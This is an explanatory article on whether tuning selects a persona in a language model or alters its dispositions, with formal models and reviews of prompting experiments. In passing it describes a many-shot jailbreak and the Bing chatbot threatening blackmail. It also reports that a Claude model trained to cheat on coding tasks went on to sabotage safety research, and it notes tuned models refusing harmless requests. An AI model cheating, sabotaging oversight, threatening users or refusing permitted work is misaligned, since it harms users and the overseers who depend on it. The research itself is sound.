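# How to test whether tuning selects a persona or changes a language model's dispositions

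## What tuning might do to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a huge collection of human writing, which lets it imitate almost any kind of writer or speaker. In *tuning*, developers train it further to answer questions helpfully and decline harmful requests. It then writes mostly as one character, a polite and knowledgeable assistant, and its answers usually vary less. Researchers disagree about how to describe this change. On one view, tuning selects a character the model could already imitate and makes it the usual speaker. On the other, tuning changes how the model itself tends to behave, whoever it is imitating. The two views predict the same behaviour in most ordinary conversations, so telling them apart takes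 experiments designed for that purpose.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Pretraining adjusts the network's billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the resulting skill as repeatedly answering what would probably follow if the text came from the public internet.

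Before tuning, a language model is called a *base model*, and nothing in its training favours a good answer over a bad one. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story from janus, a pseudonymous writer on early language models, about a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb reply. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and the reply improved. The first time, the model had continued a text that contained a question, and many such texts don't contain an expert's answer.

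Many different people wrote the training text, so to predict it well, a model has to use clues about who is speaking. A *persona* is a speaker or character that a model can imitate and whose traits are consistent across situations. A model's *persona repertoire* is the set of personas it can imitate and tell apart.

One of those characters can be an assistant, even before tuning has changed any of the model's parameters. Shanahan and colleagues describe a program that alternates between text the user types and text the model generates. Before the user's first message, the developer places a dialogue prompt that introduces a conversation with, say, a helpful and knowledgeable AI system. The prompt then gives some sample exchanges, laid out like a play with each speaker's name before the lines. When the user's question arrives, the most plausible continuation of the script is the sort of reply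 that the assistant in it would give, so the model can serve as a rough assistant.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that at any moment the text so far is compatible with many characters, some more probable than others, and that each further line narrows the range. On their account, the model has not settled on one character as an actor settles on a part. They compare it to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object and only makes each yes or no fit the answers already given. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that is equally consistent with the earlier answers.

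An assistant made by prompting alone is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text, so developers train the model further. They may have it imitate example dialogues, raise the probability of replies that people or another model preferred (preference training), or reward it for results through reinforcement learning. A model trained in any of these ways is a *tuned model*. Instead of the names in the script, a tuned model usually gets a *chat template*, fixed markers that show whose turn comes next. The *Assistant persona* is the character whose turns the model writes in this template. Much of tuning happens inside the template, so experimenters can remove the markers, or have the model write the user's turn, and see which habits remain.

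### Mode collapse

Tuning tends to make a language model's outputs less varied, an effect called *mode collapse*. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that tuning removes more variety than is necessary to make a chatbot, since some models refuse to write poems that do not rhyme.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how varied a model's answers were before and after tuning. For each of 200 questions, Liu drew ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and ten from the tuned version. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A program grouped together answers that shared enough of their wording. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.26 groups per question, out of a possible ten, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into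 one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

The size of that drop is partly due to the method. The grouping compares pairs of adjacent characters, so it measures similarity of wording, and the answers were cut off at 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens for the tuned model on 50 of the questions, the average rose to 8.30 groups. That figure is also hard to interpret, because length alone reduces overlap on this measure. Even so, 8% of the questions still gave a single group, while almost none did for the base model.

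Other tuned models collapse far less. With the same 200 questions and short answers, the tuned Mistral-7B gave 7.87 groups and the tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B gave 7.27. Tulu-3, an assistant derived from Llama-3.1-8B, gave 9.31 groups after tuning, compared with 9.46 for its base model, and Liu could not distinguish the difference from chance. Tulu-3 answers as an assistant but kept nearly all its variety on this test, so speaking as one character and giving one answer are separate effects, and an explanation of the first does not necessarily explain the second.

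### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Claude's developer Anthropic, named the first of the two views the *persona selection model* and described it in terms of probabilistic reasoning. In their account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including guesses about whether the character labelled "Assistant" might be, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative.

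Tuning then supplies evidence about the Assistant's character. Each training episode pairs a user's message with a reply. If the Assistant admits in its reply that it doesn't know something, weight shifts from guesses that it bluffs to guesses that it is candid. After many episodes, the model has a new distribution over Assistant personas (a *posterior*, in statistics), concentrated on characters who would have given the replies that training encouraged. One can predict the tuned model's behaviour in a new situation by asking what such a character would do.

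The posterior is still a distribution over personas, so the conversation can keep shifting it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain a known attack on safety training, which fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Enough examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with every request.

They accept that tuning can teach a model something new. For instance, no persona in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so on their account the model learns during tuning that the Assistant knows it. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary, describes tuning as "refining and fleshing out" the Assistant, with the refinements falling "roughly within the space of existing personas".

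The words "refining" and "roughly" make the theory quite loose. The strict form of the *persona selection* hypothesis holds that tuning changes how probable each persona is but does not change the personas themselves. This form is better to test because an experiment can refute it. But such a result may not refute the looser theory, which allows tuning to change a persona somewhat by refining it. *R²A* (2026) makes a related distinction between which persona a model adopts and how the model then carries it out.

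Most of this view is older than its name, and *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces it to work by janus and by Andreas in 2022 and to the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. janus called GPT a simulator and likened it to physics, whose laws govern every event regardless of what the people involved want. Shanahan and colleagues held that a base model has no authentic voice underneath its characters, and wrote that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". Their paper was explicitly about the base model, though, and the claim that the same picture holds after tuning is contested.

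### The case for a changed disposition

janus doubted that it does. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus wrote in 2022 while at the AI company Conjecture, compares OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned relative, text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same evasive reply every time. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

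A persona could explain the favourite number, since people have favourite numbers too. So janus rewrote the prompt to make the number the result of a fair die roll, which the speaker merely reports. The tuned model still had a favourite, now the highest number on the die. janus also changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue. The continuation fit the change at first, but often drifted back to nearly the same final sentence. The base model's text did not drift back this way, even at settings that made its most likely tokens even more likely. janus concluded that the tuned model had stopped acting like a simulator and that its behaviour, on prompts like these, looked more like that of a goal-directed agent.

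The same essay also has evidence for selection. When the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter spread of random numbers than the base model did. If tuning selects a persona, the habit should disappear when the prompt changes who is speaking, as it did here. In a correction at the top of the essay, janus explains having assumed that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by reinforcement learning from human feedback and later learning that it had not. The observations therefore describe a tuned model but don't show which kind of training was responsible.

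The rival hypothesis, *disposition change*, is that tuning changes the model's behavior in ways that reweighting its earlier personas could not. This is plausible because tuning adjusts parameters to make the encouraged replies more probable, without any reference to personas. The parameters that produce the Assistant's sentences also help produce every other character's, so a habit learned in the Assistant's turns may be stored in parameters that all the characters share.

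Under this hypothesis, a changed disposition could be as simple as a general tendency to produce one stock sentence, with no hidden goals behind it. A tuned model could still play a pirate, but the hypothesis predicts that tuning will also have changed the pirate, in a way that how the base model plays pirates does not explain.

In a stronger version of this view, tuning gives the model goals or agency that belong to no persona. Anthropic lists this as an open question. The company also worries that longer and more intensive tuning could make models less persona-like, and says that the scale of tuning rose substantially during 2025. Evidence from small models of a few years ago may therefore understate the case for disposition change in current models.

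Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's internal activations that track character traits still steer the model after tuning, even when they were extracted early in pretraining. This favours the view that tuning selects a persona. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute, such as gender. This is some evidence against the idea that tuning leaves the personas unchanged.

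### One joke, two explanations

Suppose a tuned model, asked for a joke, tells the same one about a scarecrow nine times out of ten, while its base model tells a different joke almost every time. Persona selection and disposition change can both explain this. Under persona selection, the base model was sampling from many joke-telling characters, and tuning put most of the weight on one inoffensive character who usually tells the scarecrow joke. Under disposition change, training raised the probability of the scarecrow joke after any request for a joke, no matter which character is telling it. Both explanations fit the joke counts, so counting more carefully won't distinguish them.

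Changing the speaker could help show whether the scarecrow joke is a habit of the Assistant persona or of the model more widely. An experimenter might ask for a scene in which a bitter old sailor tells a joke in a bar, or drop the chat template and have the model continue a comedian's published routine. If the sailor tells a different joke, the habit belonged to the Assistant. If he also tells the scarecrow joke, something wider has changed. That result would still be ambiguous, because the model may be writing the Assistant persona's idea of a sailor, in which case the joke would still reflect the Assistant's habit.

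Whether tuning selects a persona or changes the model's dispositions matters much more for refusals than for jokes. If a model declines to help with weapons only because the Assistant persona would decline, then a conversation that makes another character more probable could remove the refusal. Shanahan and colleagues write that a dialogue, as it grows, overwrites the brief description the agent started from, and that users can coax the agent, on purpose or by accident, into a role its designers never intended. They cite the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, which threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them. If training had instead changed its general dispositions, the model would still refuse in those other roles.

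The same holds for bad traits, but their persistence is a problem. If context brought out a harmful persona, a change of context might remove it, whereas a harmful disposition would still affect the model's behaviour when it plays a kind character. Later tests rely most on the case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. For instance, Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

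## Stating the two hypotheses so that a test can separate them

Both hypotheses could explain the scarecrow joke because neither specified which of the model's probabilities tuning may change. To specify them, write x for the prompt, y for the reply and z for the persona who gives it. A model that can imitate many speakers then has the output distribution

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every persona in the repertoire. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight persona z has once the model has read the prompt. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability that z would give reply y. Statisticians call a sum like this a *mixture*. If an inoffensive comic has weight 0.02 after a request for a joke, and he tells the scarecrow joke 90% of the time, he contributes 0.018 to its probability.

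By Bayes' rule, the weight p(z | x) is proportional to p(z) · p(x | z), where p(z) is the persona's *prior*, its probability before any prompt, and p(x | z) measures how well the prompt fits that persona. Under the strict form of persona selection, tuning changes only p(z). Disposition change covers the other possibilities, in which tuning changes what a persona would say, adds a persona the base model could not imitate, or changes how strongly a given prompt favors each persona.

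Changing only the prior has a consequence that an experimenter can check. If q is the tuned model's distribution and p the base model's, then for any two personas A and B,

log [q(A | x) / q(B | x)] = log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] + c

with the same constant c for every prompt x. Suppose tuning makes the Assistant persona a thousand times more probable relative to a pirate. A vague prompt that used to leave the two even now gives the Assistant odds of a thousand to one. But a prompt that opens with a page from a ship's log might favour the pirate by a million to one in the base model, and after tuning he is still ahead by a thousand to one. So under persona selection the other characters should come back, unchanged, when the prompt gives enough evidence for them.

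In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make statements typical of a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They varied the vector's strength and put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. In their formula, each example adds evidence for the persona, and the vector shifts the persona's prior odds by a constant. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

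That experiment changed activations in a model that was already tuned, so it is not evidence about what tuning does. But the same plot, of the log-odds of the persona's answer against the number of examples, would also work for comparing a base model with its tuned version. Under persona selection, the two curves should differ by a constant. If each example shifts the log-odds less in the tuned model than in the base model, tuning has changed how context determines the persona.

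*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's behaviour in a similar way. *Persona selection* is the distribution over persona states given the task and any persona description, and *persona realization* is the distribution over complete outputs given the task and the state. This definition of selection is looser than the strict hypothesis, because selection can change separately for each task. If a model learns to be cautious about medicine and bold about mathematics, only its selection has changed in this sense. A single new prior could produce that pattern only if the base model already had a character who behaves that way, or already linked cautious characters with medical questions.

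They also measure against a different standard. Their *selection gap* is the usefulness a model loses by entering the wrong persona state for a task, and their *realization gap* is what it loses by performing the chosen state badly. Both are distances from an ideal policy. To compare a tuned model with its base model instead, one can split the change in the same manner:

q(y | x) − p(y | x) = Σ_z [q(z | x) − p(z | x)] · p(y | x, z) + Σ_z q(z | x) · [q(y | x, z) − p(y | x, z)]

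The first sum is the part due to new weights on the personas, and the second is the part due to new behaviour within them. Strict persona selection requires the second sum to be zero. Nobody can observe z, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so they infer selection from the kind of output, such as a question or a refusal to answer. Someone who sees only the outputs can often move an effect from one sum to the other by redefining the personas.

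### A test with two personas

Suppose the base model can imitate only two personas, A and B, and each is asked two yes-or-no questions. Persona A says yes to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.8. Persona B says yes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. If A has weight w, and the questions don't favour either persona, the model says yes to the first question with probability 0.1 + 0.8w and to the second with probability 0.2 + 0.6w. With equal weights, both probabilities are 0.5.

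Suppose tuning raises the first probability to 0.9. Only w = 1 gives that value, so if tuning merely reweights A and B, the second probability must be 0.8. If the tuned model's probability of answering yes to the second question is 0.3 instead, the experimenter has refuted the hypothesis that tuning selected between A and B.

A defender of persona selection can reply that the base model also knew a persona C, who says yes to the two questions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Weights of about 0.29 on A and 0.71 on C keep the probability of yes at 0.9 for the first question and bring it to 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.1, or about 0.3, for the second. Adding C saves the hypothesis from refutation even though the tuned model's behaviour has not changed, so the test depends on fixing the repertoire of personas in advance.

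Asking more questions also helps. Suppose that, in the base model, A says yes to a third question with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.2. The weights that made the hypothesis fit the earlier answers predict 0.34 for the tuned model, which the experimenter can check. In general, a mixture of K fixed personas has only K − 1 free weights, so a long questionnaire can refute a short list of personas, but not a list that the experimenter extends after every surprising answer.

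*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports data of this kind. The researchers trained five models, already tuned as assistants, on examples of unsafe advice in one domain and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice in others. When they trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the rates of unsafe advice in the two domains fell close to a single line across models and training settings (R² = 0.97). They plotted the rates on a *probit* scale, which stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1.

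If training only moved weight from a careful persona to a reckless one, we would expect a single curve, because the medical rate would determine the weight and the weight would determine the do-it-yourself rate. If the weight were also the same in both domains, the curve would be a straight line in ordinary probabilities. A straight line on the probit scale is usually a curve in ordinary probabilities, but two fixed personas could still produce a curve if the questions carry evidence about which persona is speaking.

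The two-persona account has more trouble explaining why the curve depends on which layers the researchers trained. When they updated only the bottom three layers, the slope was 0.63, and with only the top three it was 0.37. Among models that had learned the unsafe medical behaviour well, those trained in the later layers showed less of it in other domains at the same medical rate. A single weight on two fixed personas can't produce this difference. A third persona could, for example a reckless doctor who is sensible about power tools, but then somebody should show that the model could imitate this doctor before training. For sycophancy, Mukherjee and colleagues found roughly the same line whichever layers they trained, so the two-persona account is still consistent with that result.

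### Any tuned model is a conditioned base model

There is no limit on adding personas. A short proof shows that if anything can count as evidence, we can describe any tuned model as its base model after learning something.

Suppose that for a given prompt x, tuning multiplies the probability of any reply by at most M, so that q(y | x) ≤ M · p(y | x) for every y. Let the base model write a reply y, and then accept the reply with probability

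P(E | y, x) = q(y | x) / (M · p(y | x))

where E is the event of acceptance. This number is never negative and never above 1, so it is a legitimate probability. The overall chance of acceptance is

P(E | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · q(y | x) / (M · p(y | x)) = (1/M) · Σ_y q(y | x) = 1/M

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of accepted replies is

P(y | E, x) = p(y | x) · P(E | y, x) / P(E | x) = [q(y | x) / M] / (1/M) = q(y | x)

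So the tuned model is exactly the base model conditioned on E. An event with probability 1/M carries log₂ M bits of information, which is the length of the description.

For instance, suppose tuning raises the probability of one answer from 0.01 to 0.97 and makes all the others less likely. Then M is 0.97/0.01 = 97, and log₂ M is about 6.6 bits. One could reproduce the tuned model's behaviour by sampling from the base model, always keeping the favoured answer and almost always discarding the others. On average, one would keep one sample in 97.

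Diaconis and Zabell proved the general theorem in 1982 for a person whose beliefs shift, and *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) restates and extends it. The bound M is both necessary and sufficient. With finitely many possibilities, it exists as long as none goes from zero to positive probability. Language models ordinarily give every token some probability, so for replies up to a fixed length, the bound always exists and the theorem covers every tuned model.

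Huttegger is careful about what E is. It is a formal idealization, and it need not be a proposition that the person could have entertained beforehand. The same is true of a language model: E need not correspond to any character, or to anything in the training text. One can still present it as a persona, since

p(y | x) = (1/M) · q(y | x) + (1 − 1/M) · r(y | x)

for some distribution r. On this reading the base model was always a mixture of two speakers, one of whom already behaved exactly like the tuned model and had weight 1/M. Tuning then selected him. This is the trick with persona C taken to its limit, and it would fit any result whatsoever.

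Huttegger also proves a version for several possible outcomes, which can rule out more. If a person will learn which of several mutually exclusive events is true, their earlier beliefs must be a weighted average of the beliefs they might end up with. Suppose someone claims that a family of tuned models corresponds to such a set of events, one model for each event. If the base model gives a reply with probability 0.01 and every model in the family gives it with probability 0.5 or more, no weighted average of the family can match the base model, so the claim is false. A single tuned model always meets the requirement, because r can serve as the other outcome.

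### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

A matching result holds for a common method of tuning, in which the developer rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving away from where it started. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another: KL(q, p) = Σ_y q(y | x) · log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

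Σ_y q(y | x) · r(y) − β · KL(q, p)

where r(y) is now the reward for reply y, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute q* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β · KL(q, q*). The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals q* and negative otherwise, so q* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

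This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If all rewards are zero or less, we can treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a reply passes some test. In the earlier example, if every other answer earns the same reward, raising the favoured answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.97 requires a reward advantage of about 8.1β. With a smaller β, a smaller reward advantage produces the same collapse.

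Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The training objective alone can therefore produce mode collapse, so explaining it doesn't require any assumption about personas.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses this result to interpret tuning as an update of the pretrained model, but notes that in practice explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. The theorem also describes only the optimum, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent it.

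Tuning can be a Bayesian update without being only persona selection, because applying the formula to the mixture changes both factors. It multiplies persona z's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over the replies z would have given, and it shifts z's own replies towards those with higher rewards. Suppose raters prefer short answers. The weight on a long-winded professor falls relative to the weight on a terse engineer, but the professor also becomes terser. That breaks the strict hypothesis, under which each persona's behaviour stays the same. The update fits the strict hypothesis only if all the replies a given persona would give to a prompt earn the same reward.

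The formula also applies only to prompts that appear in training. If training never included a request for a sailor's joke, the objective does not directly constrain the joke the model writes for the sailor. That joke depends on how the network generalises, and the predictions of persona selection and disposition change differ on this point.

### Restrictions that give selection content

In the proof's notation, strict persona selection means that the probability of acceptance depends only on who is speaking. An event that accepts the professor's short answers and rejects his long ones is not strict persona selection. But this requirement rules nothing out unless someone has specified who the speakers are.

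So the experimenter first needs to fix the repertoire by listing the personas and measuring their answers in the base model before looking at the tuned one. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses a fixed repertoire to predict how a human user will answer questions. It gives each persona in a dictionary a prior probability and updates these probabilities as the user's answers arrive. The method assumes that the dictionary is representative enough, and a test of tuning needs the same assumption about its list. If no mixture of the listed personas fits the tuned model's answers, either persona selection is false or the list was too short.

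A result from Zhang and colleagues shows how much depends on the list. They wrote 165 versions of a prompt describing an accountable professional and tested them on 672 questions. They measured how often the model intervened when it should, for instance by asking for missing information, and how often it did the task when nothing was wrong. Qwen3-8B scored 58.07% and 85.70% without a persona prompt, and 69.22% and 70.63% with the main one. After training, it scored 75.33% and 82.11%, a combination that none of the 165 prompts reached.

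This is some evidence that training did more than these prompts could, but it is weak evidence against persona selection. All 165 prompts described variants of one character, the comparison tested them one at a time rather than in mixtures, and the starting model had already been tuned as an assistant.

The next restriction is that the same new prior must apply to all prompts. Otherwise, a defender could choose new weights for each question, and even the pair A and B could then account for the 0.9 and 0.3 that refuted them. A reasonable weaker version holds that tuning changes the model's guess about who speaks under the Assistant label and affects only prompts that use the chat template. That version allows for a habit that disappears without the template, whereas the version with one prior for all text predicts that responses to vague prompts will also drift towards the Assistant persona,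 even without the template. Experimenters can test either version if they choose it beforehand.

Finally, the condition should have a short description. An event's improbability in bits doesn't determine how hard the event is to describe. "The speaker is a careful expert" is a short description. A list of acceptance probabilities for every reply to every prompt could be as long as a full description of the tuned model, and it couldn't be used to predict replies to a prompt that wasn't on the list.

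Explaining many changes by one shared condition can take far fewer bits than explaining each separately. Suppose tuning raises the probability of one answer from 0.01 to 0.97 on each of 200 unrelated questions. Treating each change as a separate event takes about 1,320 bits in total. But if a single persona with a prior of 1/97 already gave all 200 answers, selecting that persona takes 6.6 bits. The hypothesis must then also predict that persona's answer to question 201.

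With these restrictions, the two hypotheses predict different results in eight kinds of experiment. The disposition-change hypothesis covers several mechanisms, so its predictions are less specific, and a result against persona selection does not by itself show which mechanism is responsible.

| Test | Persona selection predicts | Disposition change predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the base model to behave like the tuned one | A short description of the right character reproduces the tuned model's answers, even on topics it doesn't mention | Differences remain after the best short description |
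| Compare a prompted persona with a trained one | The two behave alike once matched for strength | Training has effects that the prompt lacks |
| Train on narrow bad examples | Harm spreads to traits that went together in characters the base model knew | Harm may spread along other lines, such as similar tasks or wording |
| Ask the tuned model for other personas | They need stronger evidence to appear, then behave as before | They behave differently even with strong evidence |
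| Observe the model out of character | The Assistant persona's habits fade as the prompt identifies another speaker | Some habits persist whoever is speaking |
| Look for the tuned model's representations in the base model | They are already there, and tuning changes how active they are | Some are new, or have new effects on behaviour |
| Add an activation vector in place of the weight change | A vector for the persona reproduces the change across contexts | A fixed vector misses part of the change |
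| Change which personas the pretraining data contain | The same tuning produces a different assistant | The same tuning produces much the same behaviour |

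## Prompting a base model to reproduce a tuned one

If tuning only selects a character that the base model could already imitate, the right prompt should bring out the same character in the base model. To test this, an experimenter searches for the prompt that makes the base model answer most like the tuned model, then measures the remaining difference.

The experimenter collects several answers from the tuned model to each of a few hundred questions and sets half the questions aside. With the other half, they search for a prompt, made of instructions, example dialogues or both, that makes the base model answer as the tuned model does. Then they stop changing the prompt and compare the two models on the questions they set aside. Some of those questions should be on topics the prompt doesn't mention, because three sample recipes, for example, might teach the base model to write recipes in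 the tuned model's style without changing how it answers a legal question.

The comparison should cover content, style and variety separately, because a prompt can get one right and another wrong. A base model might copy the tuned model's numbered lists but fill them with bad advice. KL divergence combines all the differences in one number, and it is worth measuring in both directions. For example, a tuned model might tell the scarecrow joke 99.9% of the time and the prompted base model 30% of the time. If all other jokes are grouped together, KL(tuned, base) is only 1.2 nats, because it averages over the tuned model's jokes and the base model tells the scarecrow joke fairly often. KL(base, tuned) is 4.2 nats, because it averages over the base model's jokes and 70% of those are jokes the tuned model almost never tells.

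Neither number will be exactly zero. Two models tuned with the same recipe but different random seeds also differ somewhat, so the divergence between them is a reasonable standard for a successful imitation.

### Small differences at every token

For a whole answer, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the answers the tuned model gives:

KL(q, p) = Σ_t E_q [KL(q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

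Small divergences per token add up over a long answer. If the tuned model diverges from the prompted base model by 0.05 nats per token, the total over 300 tokens is 15 nats. A typical answer is then about e¹⁵, or 3.3 million, times more probable under the tuned model than under the prompted base model. Filtering the base model's answers to recover the tuned model's distribution, as in the earlier proof that any tuned model is a conditioned base model, would keep at most one answer in three million.

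In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words that introduce a refusal, such as "sorry". They concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an AI assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining.

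The models can still differ greatly despite these percentages, because the measure compares how tokens rank and ignores their probabilities. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.99, the ranks agree perfectly, even though the tuned model will almost never choose another token. The measure can therefore miss mode collapse entirely. It also counts every position equally, although a single "sorry" at the start can determine whether the next 200 words are an answer or a refusal.

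The base model also had help, since at each position it was given the tuned model's answer so far. By the tenth token, it was continuing text that already sounded like the tuned model. Lin and colleagues found that the divergence shrank as the answer went on. Persona selection predicts this, because the opening words are evidence about who is speaking. The hypothesis that tuning mainly gave the model a habit of opening its answers in a certain way also predicts it.

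### A few examples in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues then tried to replace the tuned model with a prompted base model. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample questions with carefully written answers. In one answer, the assistant tactfully declines to explain how to torture a friend who stole some money. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. With the prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 after tuning. Llama-2-7B rose from 2.90 without examples to 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its tuned version's 4.47. On these tests, the Llama-2-7B base model needed very few examples to start refusing harmful requests. Its safety score rose from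 1.57 without examples to 4.29 with the prompt and 4.97 with eight examples, compared with 5.00 for the tuned version.

Two models can earn the same grade and still behave differently. When someone asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the prompted Mistral-7B correctly gave the new name, while the tuned version said the name had not changed. The tuned Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, and Lin and colleagues report that their prompt avoided this kind of excessive caution. These differences give a developer reason to prefer the prompt, but in a test of persona selection they count as failures, because the prompt did not reproduce the tuned model's habits.

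In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) designed prompts specifically to make a base model imitate a tuned one. They used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of open-ended questions, 434 on controversial topics and 50 that mostly asked for advice or suggestions. The prompts contained increasing amounts of information about the tuned model. Some included the tuned model's answers to other questions, which in some cases were chosen for their similarity to the new question. The most informative prompts included a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to imitate.

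Lake and colleagues measured similarity by the share of word stems that two answers have in common. For each answer from the tuned model, they drew five from the prompted base model and recorded the closest match. With a summary in the prompt, Llama 2's closest match averaged 0.33 on the advice questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones. Pairs of answers from the tuned model averaged 0.34 and 0.36, respectively. They concluded that one can recover the tuned model's behaviour from the base model without training.

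This comparison favors the prompt because it matches the best of five imitations against an average pair of tuned answers. The base model that tells the scarecrow joke 30% of the time would tell it at least once in five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so it would usually pass. The summary also contains part of the content that the base model is supposed to produce. Since each question needs a new summary, success with this prompt doesn't show that one persona accounts for all the answers. The prompts written without reference to the target answer are better evidence for persona selection. They brought the base model closer to the tuned one, though not as close as the summaries did.

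### Help in the middle of an answer

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used a much smaller tuned model to help a base model while it was answering. The base model wrote until the probability of its most likely next token fell below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The tuned model then supplied one word, and the base model continued. In most cases, only about 10% of the tokens came from the tuned model, and most of these were formatting or phrases such as "Sure," and "So, let's".

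Fei and colleagues compared this method with the URIAL prompt on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Base model | Alone | With the URIAL prompt | Nudged | Its tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 33.8 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12.4 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.9 | 16.2 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small models could not have done this well by themselves, since they averaged 42.5, 55.7 and 31.3. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of problems and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. The base model evidently had most of the ability and needed help to apply it.

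The OLMo row shows that a single failed prompt can be misleading. URIAL made the base OLMo-7B treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, so it scored zero on a task about coin flips. With nudging, the same base model did slightly better than its tuned version. Someone who had tried only URIAL might have wrongly concluded that tuning had taught OLMo a great deal.

A nudged model can match a tuned model's average accuracy without matching its behaviour. In the coin task, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top. The large tuned Llama and Gemma models tended to answer that there was a 50% chance of tails. The nudged models made this mistake less often and scored 19.1 and 31.4 percentage points higher.

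A small share of the tokens can also carry a lot of information. With a threshold of 0.3, the base model gave a probability below 0.3 to the first token of every word the small model adds, so specifying that token takes at least log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. Thirty such words in a 300-token answer take more than 52 bits, and the next answer needs a new set of words. Nudging therefore shows that the base model can write good answers when a tuned model helps at the difficult points, but not that a single description of the Assistant persona would be enough.

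### Reproducing the lack of variety

A prompt could reproduce the tuned model's best answers without reproducing its tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, studied this tendency with the *branching factor*, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token. A branching factor of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Tuning typically lowered it by a factor of two to five, and could lower it from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

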